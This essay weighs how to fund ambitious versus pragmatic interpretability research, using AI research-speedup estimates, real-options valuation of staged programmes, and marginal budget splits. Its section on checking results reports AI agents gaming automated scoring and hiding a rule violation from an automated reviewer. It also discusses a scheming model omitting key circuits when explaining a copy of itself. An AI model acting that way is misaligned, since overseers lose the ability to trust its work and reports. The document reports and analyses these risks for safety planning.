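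Cutting the programme from four years to two raises q, the weighted chance of finishing in time, from 0.40 to 0.60 with equal leverage. The programme would then also meet deadlines between years two and four, which have a weight of 0.20. The rise is from 0.25 to 0.50 if worlds with deadlines after year four count half as much, and from 0.57 to 0.71 if they count double.

| Plan | Finishing time | q with equal leverage |
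|---|---|---|
| People do all the work | 4 years | 0.40 |
| People start now and AI joins after a year | 2 years | 0.60 |
| People wait a year, then AI speeds up everything | 2 years 4 months | 0.57 |
| People wait a year, then AI speeds up all but the first year's work | 3 years | 0.50 |

The last two rows assume that a deadline between years two and four is equally likely to fall at any point in that period. Waiting lowers q by only 0.03 if AI can speed up everything, and the team gets a year for other projects. It lowers q by 0.10 if the programme must begin with a year of work that only people can do. The choice between starting and waiting therefore depends on whether AI can speed up the first year's work.

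### What people may have to do first

AI agents are most useful when a program can score each attempt. This is often possible when they search for circuits, label neurons or run many versions of an experiment. Goodfire's neuron descriptions are one example.

Deciding what the program should score is harder to delegate to agents. Someone has to define a good explanation before agents can search for one. Causal scrubbing provides one definition, and agents could propose thousands of circuits for a program to test against it. But every technique still scores zero on the strictest tests, so those tests would give an agent no guidance. Gao also expects researchers to find flaws in the metrics as scores improve, so someone will have to keep revising the metrics.

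Agents also need problems with known answers. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* recommends that researchers focus now on benchmarks, model organisms and research proposals. Training people may take longer than preparing any of these. A commenter on the 2025 post expects a period when agents can do research but not manage it, and companies will want human experts to supervise many of them. People who start learning the field only then may be too late to help.

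A May 2026 post, *Which technical AI safety fields are going to be automated first?*, ranks interpretability second of ten fields, behind scalable oversight (supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors). Interpretability scores five out of five for how easily researchers can verify results and four out of five for AI companies' incentive to automate it. Agent foundations ranks last, with one out of five on both measures.

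The author, who was new to the field, calls the ranking rough. The top score for verification comes mainly from methods such as steering, where researchers can check whether the model's output changes, so the score is better evidence about pragmatic tools than about full reverse-engineering. The author expects new methods to need human insight, and one commenter doubts that language models can yet make novel advances in reverse-engineering. If the ranking is right, many pragmatic experiments will be among the first work that AI makes easy, so the case for waiting applies to them too, though not to audits of models that companies are about to release.

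### How well agents explain networks

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) measured how well agents explain circuits, using 84 small networks built to carry out known programs, such as counting or sorting. The agent received a list of the components in the circuit and examples of the network's inputs and outputs. It observed each component, proposed a role for it and ran an experiment to test the proposal. If the experiment refuted the proposal, the agent tried another.

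The best models chose the right role, out of five, for 79% of components and correctly described the overall task for 83% of networks. Their written explanations of components were weaker, scoring at most 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1. The circuits were also easy, averaging fewer than two components. On a harder circuit, which does arithmetic in the language model Llama-3-8B, the best agent correctly explained eight of ten components. The stronger models usually proposed roles that fitted their observations, but then planned incomplete tests, wrote code that failed or never settled the question.

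Agents also had trouble with experimental evidence in *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, September 2026), where they searched an SAE with 131,072 features for the one that best represented a concept, such as text in Portuguese. The best agent scored 65.8 overall, compared with 85.6 for features chosen by experts. The best agents came close to the experts at finding features that responded only to the right texts (92.9 against 98.9), but did much worse when the feature had to steer the model towards the concept (31.5 against 57.8). They also often misinterpreted their measurements. Generally more capable models tended to score higher, so the gap will probably narrow as models improve.

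Good scores can also be misleading. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to repeat six published circuit analyses, and its answers seemed competitive with the experts'. But the underlying model appeared to have memorised at least one of the published results and could guess others from superficial clues. A simpler system that answered in one step from a fixed set of experimental results did about as well, so the agent had not clearly benefited from choosing its own experiments.

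The experts' answers had problems too. They had described one attention head as attending to the previous token, but across 150 texts it attended most to that token in only 42% of cases. An agent that correctly disagreed with the published description would have lost marks. Haklay and colleagues propose a test that doesn't need an expert's answer. Researchers swap two components that supposedly do the same job. If the explanation is correct, the swap should have little effect.

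### How much AI speeds up research

The best public evidence on how much AI speeds up a whole research organisation is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which led the AI Futures Project to shorten its timelines. METR estimates that Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the 95% confidence interval as 1.5 to 2.8. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders have to rely heavily on METR's judgement.

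If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have increased the effective amount of research labour by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates the increase. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Progress also depends on the computing power used for training, which has not sped up in the same way, so better algorithms must be arriving perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding them takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two are equally important,

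research speed ∝ √(labour × computing power)

Doing research two to three times as fast with the same computing power takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten because good ideas get harder to find, but considers it very uncertain. Anthropic staff informally report a similar figure, about twelve.

By the same formula, ten times as much labour would make interpretability research about 3.2 times as fast (√10), close to the tripling in the example. But the speed-up depends on how much computing power a project needs. If labour matters more, with an exponent of 0.8 instead of 0.5, the speed-up is 6.3. With an exponent of 0.2, it is only 1.6. ARC's work on tiny networks is probably closer to the 0.8 case, while Gao's weight-sparse models are closer to the 0.2 case because they take so much computing power to train.

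Steps that AI can't speed up also limit the gain. One commenter on a post by Kwa considers researchers who spend half their time on work other than coding. If more coding can't substitute for that work, even instant coding would at most double their output.

Safety research may also speed up later than capabilities research. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* forecasts that most areas of capabilities research will become ten times faster before safety research does, because their results are easier to measure and they depend more on engineering. The public also can't tell how much computing power Anthropic gives to safety. METR had planned to check how the company split it between safety and capabilities, but Anthropic dropped the check partway through the assessment.

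### Checking the results and trusting the researchers

Agents sometimes cheat even when a program scores their work. In Anthropic's experiment, one agent found that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually right, so it ignored the weak supervisor and had the strong model choose that answer. Chen and colleagues detected cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, including cases where agents hid a rule violation from the automated reviewer. The true rate could be higher because they may have missed some cases.

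Even a method that succeeds without cheating may not work in a new setting. When Anthropic tried its agents' best method on Claude Sonnet 4, using its production training system, it found no statistically significant improvement. The company suggests that the main bottleneck in alignment research could shift from coming up with ideas to checking results. It also warns that AI could eventually produce an "alien science" that people struggle to verify.

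*Can we safely automate alignment research* distinguishes between judging an AI's research by its output and judging it by the process that produced it. For interpretability, judging the output means testing whether an explanation predicts what the network does. Barez's *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* proposes another test, whether an explanation helps an expert notice a model's mistakes. For example, a doctor might see that a diagnostic model had made an assumption that doesn't hold for a particular patient. This test would work less well for a scheming model, whose answers might contain no mistakes.

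Judging the process includes deciding whether to trust the AI researcher, which is one of the things people want interpretability for. A scheming model asked to explain a copy of itself would have a reason to leave out the most important circuit, and an omission may be harder to notice than a false claim. People can reduce the risk by having several different models study the same network, and by including model organisms with known flaws among the networks to be studied. They could also use probes and NLAs to examine the AI researchers themselves. Those tools would have to work before the hand-over, so a plan to let AI finish the reverse-engineering also needs pragmatic research now.

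### The time between capable assistants and the deadline

AI can finish a programme only if there is enough time between the arrival of capable AI researchers and the deadline:

time available × speed-up ≥ years of human work remaining

In the example, three years of work remain when AI researchers become available. Working three times as fast as people, they would finish in one year. If they became available only six months before the deadline, they would have to work six times as fast as people, who would still need time to check and adopt the results.

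That period may already have begun. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's July 2026 models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research, but that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks a naive extrapolation leaves less than a year before full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. The assessment identified no clear bottleneck that would prevent this, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

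The increase in q from 0.40 to 0.60 is therefore probably too optimistic. It depends on AI labour arriving in time, and all of the gain comes from the 20% chance that the deadline falls between years two and four. If the deadline is earlier, even a two-year programme finishes too late, and if it is later, the four-year programme would have finished anyway. If AI labour has only an even chance of halving the programme's length in those middle cases, q is 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.20, or 0.50.

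The calculation also keeps the deadline forecast fixed, although AI that speeds up interpretability will probably speed up other AI research and bring the deadline closer. Suppose METR's findings lead the funder to move ten percentage points of probability from deadlines after year four to deadlines within two years. With equal leverage, q is then 0.50 for a two-year programme and falls to 0.30 for a four-year one. AI labour still adds 0.20 to q, but half of that gain only offsets the earlier deadline.

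## Valuing an unfinished programme as an option

A funder considering the four-year reverse-engineering programme can pay for the first year and use what it learns to decide whether to fund the other three. Economists call this a real option, meaning the right, but not the obligation, to make, expand or abandon an investment after learning more. They borrowed the idea from financial options, such as the call option, which lets its holder buy a share at a fixed price. The holder gains if the share rises above that price, and otherwise loses only what the option cost.

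Real-options theory can support either waiting or starting early, depending largely on whether researchers would get the missing information anyway or only by doing the work.

### When waiting pays

The usual rule is to invest if a project's net present value is positive, meaning its benefits exceed its costs after discounting both to today. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1982) showed that this rule can be badly wrong when the investment is irreversible. It gives the example of a canal through Everglades National Park. The government can't get the park back after digging the canal, but if it waits, it can still dig next year. It should therefore compare building now with the best plan for building later, as well as with never building.

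Dixit and Pindyck made irreversibility central to *Investment under Uncertainty*, their detailed 1994 book on how firms should decide whether and when to invest. Waiting has value when the investor can't recover the money and can delay spending it, conditions that Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, considers typical of most investment. Research clearly meets the first condition, since nobody can recover a year's salaries or computing costs. It meets the second less well when the steps have to be done in sequence.

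McDonald and Siegel calculated how far benefits should exceed costs before an investor stops waiting. They also considered an opportunity that may suddenly become worthless at an unknown date, which is roughly how a research deadline works. For an investor who is indifferent to risk and expects no upward or downward trend in the benefits, the threshold is

V/F = b / (b − 1), where ½σ²b(b − 1) = r + λ

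Here V is the present value of the benefits, F is the cost, σ² is the variance of the yearly percentage change in V, r is the interest rate, and λ is the yearly chance that the opportunity disappears. Suppose σ² and r are both 0.02. If λ is zero, b is 2, so the investor should wait until the benefits are twice the cost. If λ is 10%, b rises to 4 and the threshold falls to 4/3 of the cost.

A near deadline weakens the case for waiting and also makes the option less valuable. When V equals F, investing immediately gains nothing, but the right to invest later is worth 25% of the cost without a deadline and about 11% with one. The model assumes that investors secure the full benefits as soon as they invest. A research programme takes years to produce its benefits, so starting early reduces the risk from the deadline but doesn't remove it.

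### When starting small pays

*Investments of Uncertain Cost* (Pindyck, 1992) defines technical uncertainty as uncertainty about how much time, effort and material a project will need, which can be resolved only by doing the work. It contrasts this with uncertainty about outside conditions, such as wages or regulations, which change whether or not anyone is working on the project.

Two small examples show why the difference matters. In the first, a firm can pay $1 for the first phase of a project that will be worth $2.80 when complete. The first phase has an even chance of finishing the project; otherwise, the project needs a second phase costing $4. The firm can find out whether it needs the second phase only by doing the first, not by waiting. The expected cost of completing the project is $3, so committing to all of it loses 20 cents on average. But if the firm stops when the first phase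 doesn't finish the project, it gains 0.5 × $2.80 − $1, or 40 cents, on average.

In the other example, a project worth $3.20 costs $3 today, and next year it will cost either $2 or $4 with equal probability. Investing now gains 20 cents. Waiting, and investing only if the cost falls, gains 0.5 × (3.20 − 2), or 60 cents, on average. The firm should wait because it will learn next year's cost without having to invest first.

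In Pindyck's fuller model, a firm facing no uncertainty should start a project worth 10 if it costs less than about 8.9. The limit on expected cost rises to 13.8 if technical uncertainty makes the standard deviation of the total cost equal to the expected cost. It falls to 4.9 if the only uncertainty is that outside costs fluctuate by about 20% a year. Pindyck expects technical uncertainty to matter far more than these fluctuations in research and development, which favours starting.

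Outside uncertainty can matter more than technical uncertainty, even in a technically difficult project. Pindyck applied the model to American nuclear power plants in late 1982, when regulations were changing unpredictably. Technical uncertainty was substantial, but regulatory uncertainty had more effect on the decision whether to keep building. Under his highest estimate of regulatory uncertainty, utilities should have halted even some plants that were 40% complete.

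Ambitious interpretability has both kinds of uncertainty. Nobody will learn whether researchers can explain how millions of neurons work together unless someone tries. A funder can learn more about the deadline by waiting, as forecasters did when METR published its November estimate. A funder who waits can also get technical results from other teams without paying for them. For example, one who put off a decision from September to November 2026 would have got Goodfire's neuron results.

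### A pilot and a follow-on

In the running example, whose numbers are all invented, the programme consists of a one-year pilot and a follow-on that would take people another three years. The unit of value is the benefit of one researcher-year of applied work. The pilot's staff and computing power could otherwise have produced 10 units through applied work, so 10 is subtracted from the value of any plan that includes the pilot. A plan with a value above zero therefore does better than spending the same resources on applied work.

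The pilot has a 0.2 chance of passing criteria the funder has set in advance. The follow-on costs 60 and has a 0.5 chance of succeeding if the pilot passes and a 0.02 chance if it fails. Success is worth 500 if it comes before the deadline. The probability that a success comes in time, q, is calculated from the timeline weights.

If the funder commits to both stages at the start, the total chance of success is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.02, or 0.116. The expected benefit is 500 × 0.116 × q, or 58q, and the cost is 70:

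value of committing to everything = 58q − 70

This is negative even if the programme is certain to finish in time, so a funder who looked only at the whole programme would reject it on any timeline.

A funder who can stop has a better plan. After a pass, the follow-on has an expected benefit of 250q and costs 60. After a failure, the expected benefit is at most 10, so the funder stops. The value of the plan is

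value of stopping after a failed pilot = 0.2 × (250q − 60) − 10 = 50q − 22

It is positive when q is above 0.44. The table gives the values for four of the example's earlier estimates of q.

| q | Assumption | Commit to everything | Stop after a failed pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Late worlds count half | −55.5 | −9.5 |
| 0.40 | Equal leverage | −46.8 | −2 |
| 0.57 | Late worlds count double | −36.9 | 6.5 |
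| 0.60 | Equal leverage, and AI labour halves the programme's length | −35.2 | 8 |

The right to stop adds a lot of value in every row, but it makes the programme worth funding only in the last two. At q = 0.40, the money is better spent on applied work. The more cautious estimate of 0.50 for AI labour gives a value of 3.

Once a programme has passed its pilot, the pilot's cost of 10 has already been spent, so the follow-on is worth funding whenever 250q exceeds 60, or q is above 0.24. At q = 0.40, continuing has a net value of 40. The same funder would therefore be right to continue a programme that had passed its pilot while refusing to start a new one.

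The pilot is worth paying for only if it separates promising programmes from unpromising ones. If its result were uninformative, the chance of success would be 0.116 whether the programme passed or failed, and the follow-on, worth 58q at a cost of 60, would not be worth funding whatever the value of q. Even with an informative pilot, a funder who stops after every failure still gives up about 14% of the possible successes, because programmes that fail the pilot but would have succeeded account for 0.016 of the 0.116.

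### When news about the deadline is coming

So far q has been a single number, but a funder may know much more about the deadline by the time the pilot ends. Suppose q is equally likely to be 0.8 or 0.1, and the funder will learn which after a year. The average is 0.45, so a funder who had to decide on the whole plan today would value it at 50 × 0.45 − 22, or 0.5.

A funder who can use the news does better. If q turns out to be 0.8 and the pilot has passed, the follow-on brings in 200 at a cost of 60. If q is 0.1, it would bring in only 25, so the funder doesn't buy it even after a pass. The value becomes

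0.5 × 0.2 × (200 − 60) − 10 = 4

The value rises from 0.5 to 4 entirely because the funder avoids paying for a follow-on that isn't worth funding. Uncertainty about timelines can therefore make a staged programme more valuable, provided that the funder learns more before the expensive stage and is willing to act on it. Smaller updates might add nothing. If q turned out to be either 0.6 or 0.3, the average would still be 0.45, but the follow-on would be worth funding after a pass in both cases, so the value would stay at 0.5.

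The funder could also wait for the news before paying for the pilot. With q at 0.8, the whole plan is worth 50 × 0.8 − 22 = 18, and with q at 0.1 the funder never starts. The two cases are equally likely, so if delay did no harm, waiting would be worth 9, compared with 4 for starting now. The difference is the cost of the pilot, which the funder would avoid half the time. Starting now is better only if the year's delay would cut the good-case q from 0.8 to below 0.6. If the yearly risk is constant and a four-year programme has a 0.8 chance of finishing in time, a five-year one has a chance of about 0.76, so waiting is better in this example.

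Waiting is better here because the case for starting was weak and the news was decisive. Real news about timelines is seldom so clear, and the AI Futures Project's forecasts moved both later and earlier within a year. If q is 0.60 and the funder expects to learn nothing, delay only loses time. Waiting a year for AI labour would lower q from 0.60 to 0.57 or 0.50, and the value from 8 to 6.5 or 3, depending on how much of the work AI can speed up. The funder also needs a team that can still run the pilot a year later, and rebuilding one that has disbanded is expensive.

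### Where the analogy fails

Someone who holds an option on a share can look up the share's price at any time but can't improve the company. Adner and Levinthal, in *What Is Not a Real Option* (2004), argue that option theory applies less well the further a project departs from these conditions. Research departs from both, because no market sets a price for half an explanation of a neural network, and researchers affect how their own project turns out.

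Those people can also keep finding reasons to continue. Adner and Levinthal point out that a team can prove that a project has succeeded but never that it has failed, since more time or another approach might have worked. ARC's failure to fully explain a model with 432 parameters shows only that one group did not manage it with the effort it spent. A failed pilot may even suggest a promising new direction, which the team will want to follow, partly because its members know the project best and partly because their careers depend on it. Adner and Levinthal heard of one high-technology firm that had a "death row" of projects it had formally agreed should end but kept reprieving.

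The option value in the example depends heavily on whether the funder stops after a failed pilot. At q = 0.60, the staged plan is worth 8, and each follow-on bought after a failed pilot loses 54. If the funder bought the follow-on after 19% of failed pilots, the expected loss would cancel the whole gain. Adner and Levinthal recommend limiting in advance what a project may pursue and for how long. They accept that this will waste some discoveries made along the way, which is a real drawback for exploratory research like the project on a chatbot's "Assistant" character.

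Unlike a financial option, an unfinished research programme has no expiry date written into a contract. McDonald and Siegel's formula allows for an unknown date if the investor knows the yearly chance of expiry, but for AI timelines that chance is disputed. Longer-lived options are worth more, so a funder who assumes the deadline is later than it is will overvalue the programme. The deadline may also pass unnoticed, and a team could keep working after its results have stopped mattering.

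The holder of this option also does not own the benefits. One of McDonald and Siegel's main cases is a monopolist whose patent or trade secret keeps competitors out. Companies without such protection have a reason to invest before a rival does. A safety funder should be glad if someone else finishes first, so it has a reason to hold back. Suppose q is 0.60, and there is an even chance that another funder will run the same pilot and publish the result just as quickly. Running the pilot is worth 8. Leaving it to the other funder is worth 9, because the result is worth 18 to anyone who can then fund the follow-on, and the funder has a 50% chance of getting it free. If both funders reason like this, nobody runs the pilot. Funders can avoid the problem by telling each other what they plan to support.

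The probabilities are guesses too. If the chance of passing the pilot were 0.1 instead of 0.2, the plan would need a q above 0.64, and if it were 0.3, a q above 0.37 would be enough. Few people could confidently choose among these three pilot probabilities for a new research agenda. The value of success is just as uncertain. At q = 0.60, the plan breaks even if success is worth about 367 instead of 500. Companies have similar trouble with much more familiar investments. Graham (2022), in *Presidential Address*, surveyed chief financial officers and found that companies rely on miscalibrated internal forecasts, which they consider reliable only two years ahead.

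Noisy results can undermine the advice to stay flexible. *Toward a behavioral theory of real options* presents a model in which greater uncertainty can make commitment to one path more effective than flexibility, contrary to the standard result. An investor who reacts to every misleading signal may abandon good projects and continue bad ones. A funder who would judge a pilot mainly by whether its results looked impressive should take this risk seriously.

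All this makes it easy to use "option value" as an excuse, since a supporter of any project can say that it keeps a possibility open. Adner and Levinthal warn that option reasoning can justify investments that destroy value when people wrongly assume that someone will stop them. The finance magazine CFO describes a similar misuse during the internet boom, when loose talk of "growth options" may have helped to inflate share prices. A careful calculation could instead suggest that shares were overpriced, as when Eduardo Schwartz, a finance professor, used real-options theory to value Amazon's shares at about $12 while they were selling for about $76.

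A claim that a reverse-engineering programme has option value is worth little unless its supporters can name the later decision, the information that would change it, and roughly when that information will be available. If the funder would continue whatever happened, the right formula is 58q − 70.

### Evidence from corporate research

Few companies calculate the value of real options. *CFO* reports that a 2000 survey of senior executives by the consultancy Bain found that 9% used the method, and that 32% of users had dropped it that year, compared with an average of 11% for all the management tools in the survey. *The Use of Real Options Theory in Scandinavia's Largest Companies* (Horn, Kjærland and colleagues, 2015) is based on answers from 384 finance chiefs. Only 6% used the method, though the figure was 20% among companies that spent more than 8% of revenue on research. None treated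 it as their main method. But 70% of the finance chiefs were not familiar with it, so its unpopularity is weak evidence about whether it works.

Studies of staging, in which a company funds a project in steps and reviews it between them, are more informative. *Staging innovation projects* (Andries and Hünermund, 2014) compared German firms' spending on innovation with their sales of new products. Staging increased the return on that spending for firms that wanted incremental improvements, but not for those that wanted radical ones. In a plain account of the study in *Managing Innovation*, Hünermund (2014) explains that managers can't set subgoals or strict criteria for stopping when a project is too radical.

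This weakens the case for staging the ambitious agenda, which resembles radical innovation far more than the pragmatic one does. Pragmatic projects have measurable tasks and short horizons, so staging should suit them, but they need it less because each requires little investment. The finding does not rule out a staged reverse-engineering programme, but it suggests that the hardest part will be designing a pilot whose result helps predict how the follow-on would go.

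The same research found that firms short of money tended to abandon staged projects before they had learned enough to judge them. A later analysis of 2,790 German firms, *Firm-level effects of staged investments in innovation* (Andries and Hünermund, 2020), found that staging led well-funded firms to start and abandon more projects than financially constrained firms did. Andries and Hünermund link this to overoptimism and to managers having more freedom. A small funder might therefore end a programme at the first disappointment, while a rich one might start too many.

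Other studies are more favourable to staging. *The Effect of Staged Project Management on Product Innovation* (2023), a survey of Japanese firms, reports that firms using staging were more likely to bring new products to market. The effect was stronger when managers gave feedback between stages, but whether and how firms set milestones made no difference. This suggests that research funders may gain more from discussing what a team has learned than from setting an elaborate list of targets, though they still need a rule for when to stop funding.

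The most impressive figure comes from drug development. Chorus, a unit of Eli Lilly, uses a small staff and outside laboratories to run cheap early tests of whether a drug works. According to *Changing R&D models in research-based pharmaceutical companies*, it has been 3 to 10 times as productive as Lilly's traditional model. Chorus also had lower overheads, among other differences, so early testing may not explain the whole gain. Drug developers also have a much clearer idea than interpretability researchers of what a successful early trial looks like. McGrath and Nerkar (2003) found that drug companies' patenting fits option reasoning too, but this finding doesn't show whether the companies profit from it.

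*Real Options Logic Revisited* separates the often conflated practices of funding in sequence, starting small, and moving resources between projects. Funding in sequence was associated with higher sales of new products. Starting small and moving resources had no clear effect individually, but firms that did both, or neither, did better than firms that did only one. After accounting for these patterns, the study found no significant advantage for real-options reasoning over other ways of allocating resources. Like the German and Japanese surveys, it compares firms that chose their own methods, so better management could explain some of the differences.

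The finding about combinations fits the arithmetic of the example. A small pilot is useful to a funder who will move the researchers to other work if it fails and find another 60 units if it passes. A funder who can't move the researchers will keep funding work that has failed its pilot, and one who can't find the 60 units will spend 10 on a result that nobody can follow up.

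## Dividing people and money at the margin

The option calculation helps a funder decide whether to start one reverse-engineering programme. Most funders and team leaders have a budget for several projects, so they also have to decide how much each agenda should get. That depends on the marginal return, the benefit of adding one more researcher or dollar.

### The equal-margin rule

Marginal returns usually diminish as an agenda grows, because researchers take the most promising problems first and later arrivals increasingly duplicate their work. SAEs may be an example. Google DeepMind's interpretability team worked on them for much of 2024 and then cut back. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team still considered SAEs useful, but not enough to justify how much the field was investing in them.

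With diminishing returns, a funder gets the most from a budget when the last dollar spent on each agenda brings the same benefit. If the last dollar brings more benefit in applied work than in reverse-engineering, moving money to applied work increases the total benefit until the difference disappears.

To turn this rule into a split, the funder has to assume how fast returns diminish. Suppose, as in the earlier model of leverage, that benefits grow with the logarithm of spending, so doubling the spending always adds the same amount. If x goes to reverse-engineering and y to applied work,

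total benefit = a ln x + b ln y

where a and b are the weights of the two agendas. One more dollar adds a/x if it goes to reverse-engineering and b/y if it goes to applied work. These are equal when x/y = a/b, so

share for reverse-engineering = a / (a + b)

In the running example, applied work has a weight of 1 and reverse-engineering has a weight of q, its weighted chance of finishing in time. At q = 0.40, a funder with 14 researchers would assign 4 to reverse-engineering and 10 to applied work. The marginal returns are then equal, since 0.4/4 and 1/10 are both 0.1. The table gives the shares for all four values of q and shows how they change if success in reverse-engineering is worth three times as much.

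| q | Assumption | Ambitious share | Ambitious share if success is worth three times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Late worlds count half | 20% | 43% |
| 0.40 | Equal leverage | 29% | 55% |
| 0.57 | Late worlds count double | 36% | 63% |
| 0.60 | Equal leverage, and AI labour halves the programme's length | 38% | 64% |

These are shares of money, not of people. If computing costs make each reverse-engineer twice as expensive as an applied researcher, 29% of the money pays for only about 17% of the people. The weight of 1 is right only if applied results always arrive in time. If only 80% of them did, the reverse-engineering share at q = 0.40 would be 0.4/1.2, or 33%.

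### The value of success

The last column of the table depends on a multiplier, m. It measures how much a dollar of reverse-engineering would achieve compared with a dollar of applied work, if both agendas had the same budget and the deadline were no obstacle. The share is mq / (1 + mq).

The multiplier, m, affects the split more than anything in the timeline calculation. Going from the lowest q in the table to the highest raises the share from 20% to 38%, while at q = 0.40, raising m from one third to ten takes the share from 12% to 80%. Well-informed people could easily disagree by that much, because m covers both how valuable a complete account of a network would be and whether anybody can produce one. A funder with a precise estimate of q but only a guess at m still doesn't know the right split to within a factor of two.

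The option example gives one way to estimate m. A funder who stops after a failed pilot spends 10 + 0.2 × 60 = 22 units on average and expects a benefit of 50q, or about 2.3q per unit. Applied work yields 1 per unit. If those were the marginal returns with equal budgets, m would be 2.3 and the share at q = 0.40 would be 48%. A funder who committed to the whole programme from the start would expect 58q for 70 units, which would make m 0.83 and the share 25%, so being willing to stop nearly doubles the share.

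This is consistent with the earlier finding that the pilot is not worth funding at q = 0.40. At that value, the staged plan returns 0.91 per unit, slightly less than applied work. If the budget is divided equally between the agendas, that is a reason to move some of the ambitious money to applied work, but only a little, because the funder cuts the weakest ambitious projects first and the last dollar spent on the remaining ones then returns more.

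### When to concentrate instead

The equal-margin rule works very badly if returns increase with spending. Suppose the benefit from each kind of work is the square of its share of the budget, multiplied by 0.4 for reverse-engineering and by 1 for applied work. Marginal returns are then equal when reverse-engineering gets 71% of the budget, which gives a total benefit of 0.29, the lowest of any split. Dividing the budget equally gives 0.35, and spending it all on applied work gives 1.

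Nobody knows which case applies to reverse-engineering. DeepMind's team suspects that networks have some clear structure that explains the main influences on their behaviour, plus a long tail of messier rules that also affect performance. If so, each further piece of the explanation will take more work than the last, but much of the benefit of a complete account may come only once researchers have explained the tail too.

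A minimum team size also makes a smooth split impossible. To allow for agendas that get no researchers, the funder can replace ln x with ln(1 + x), which is zero when nobody works on the agenda. With 14 researchers and q = 0.40, the best number of reverse-engineers is then about 3.6. If a team needed at least five people to achieve anything, the funder should round up to five, which gives a total benefit of 3.02, compared with 2.71 for applied work alone. If the minimum were ten, the total would be 2.57, so the funder should fund only applied work. A small funder can sometimes avoid this problem by paying for an extra person on an existing team, if someone there is senior enough to supervise them.

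Staged programmes also make spending uneven. A 29% share of a 100-unit budget covers the 10-unit pilot but not the 60-unit follow-on. The staged plan costs 10 units four times out of five, and 70 when the pilot passes and the follow-on goes ahead. A funder should therefore treat the share as an average over several programmes, because a strict yearly limit would block the follow-on after a successful pilot.

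### How many people work on each agenda

A funder's money adds to what everyone else spends, so the formula should apply to the field's total. If reverse-engineering already gets more than its target share of that total, a small funder should put everything into applied work, even if the target is 55%.

The most detailed headcount is Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025). It estimates that reverse-engineering has 100 to 200 full-time equivalents (two people working half-time count as one) and pragmatic interpretability has 30 to 60. Reverse-engineering's share of the combined total is therefore between 63% (100 of 160) and 87% (200 of 230). At q = 0.40, the formula gives a share in that range only if m is between about 4 and 17. At the midpoints of the two estimates, 150 and 45, a funder aiming for a 55% share would want 80 more pragmatic researchers before adding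 anyone to reverse-engineering, and one aiming for 29% would want 330 more.

That apparently strong case for pragmatic work depends on how the research is labelled. Arb Research lists several other kinds of work on model internals separately. It puts 50 to 100 people on monitoring concepts, such as deception, in a model's activations, 20 to 100 on activation engineering (mostly steering), and 10 to 50 on lie detection. Most of this work counts as pragmatic if projects are classified by what result would count as success. Sparse coding, which is largely SAE research, has another 50 to 100 people and could go under either heading.

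| Classification | Ambitious | Pragmatic | Ambitious share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the two named categories | 100–200 | 30–60 | 63–87% |
| Concept monitoring, activation engineering and lie detection added to pragmatic work | 100–200 | 110–310 | 24–65% |
| The same, with sparse coding added to ambitious work | 150–300 | 110–310 | 33–73% |

In the second row, the midpoints of the ranges are 150 and 210, which makes the ambitious share 42%. The funder aiming for 55% should now add about 100 people to reverse-engineering before adding anyone to pragmatic work. This reverses the earlier advice, even though the forecast and the multiplier are the same.

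The estimates are also rough. The reviewers spent about two hours on each entry and used only public information. People can appear in several categories, so adding the categories counts some of them twice. The entry for pragmatic interpretability has the same ten names and the same estimate of 30 to 60 as a catch-all entry called "Other interpretability", so the estimate may not come from a separate count. The names include Amodei, who runs a company, and David Chalmers, a philosopher. The reverse-engineering entry includes a paper on AI agents that audit models, which is pragmatic work by most standards.

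*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 full-time equivalents work on technical AI safety, up from about 300 in 2022. The two named interpretability categories would make up 22–43% of that total. But Arb Research counts more than 500 people in just one other category, the routine work of adjusting models' behaviour after their initial training, so the two counts are clearly based on different definitions of the field.

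The review covers work up to November 2025 and estimates that the field is growing by around 20% a year. Equal growth in both agendas would leave their shares unchanged, but a few teams changing direction could shift them. If 30 of the 150 reverse-engineers had switched to pragmatic work since then, reverse-engineering's share of the two named categories would have fallen from 77% to 62%.

It is even harder to tell how money is divided, since Arb Research does not collate public funding figures. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI's leaders discussed buying Goodfire while OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches. A company's price depends on expected profits, so it is weak evidence of research spending, and Goodfire's methods could serve either agenda. But if AI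 companies are willing to pay that much for interpretability, a charity can probably do more good by funding work that no company would buy.

### DeepMind's case for moving the next researcher

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, DeepMind's team argues for moving the next researcher towards pragmatism, partly because it expects the field to do more curiosity-driven basic science than its value justifies. Many researchers find this kind of work the most appealing.

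The team is much less sure whether reverse-engineering is overcrowded. It has the impression that most people in the field are not taking a pragmatic approach, but curiosity-driven science includes more than reverse-engineering. The team says researchers often discussed reverse-engineering, but what they did in practice is harder to establish. The headcounts support this caution because they don't show which agenda is larger.

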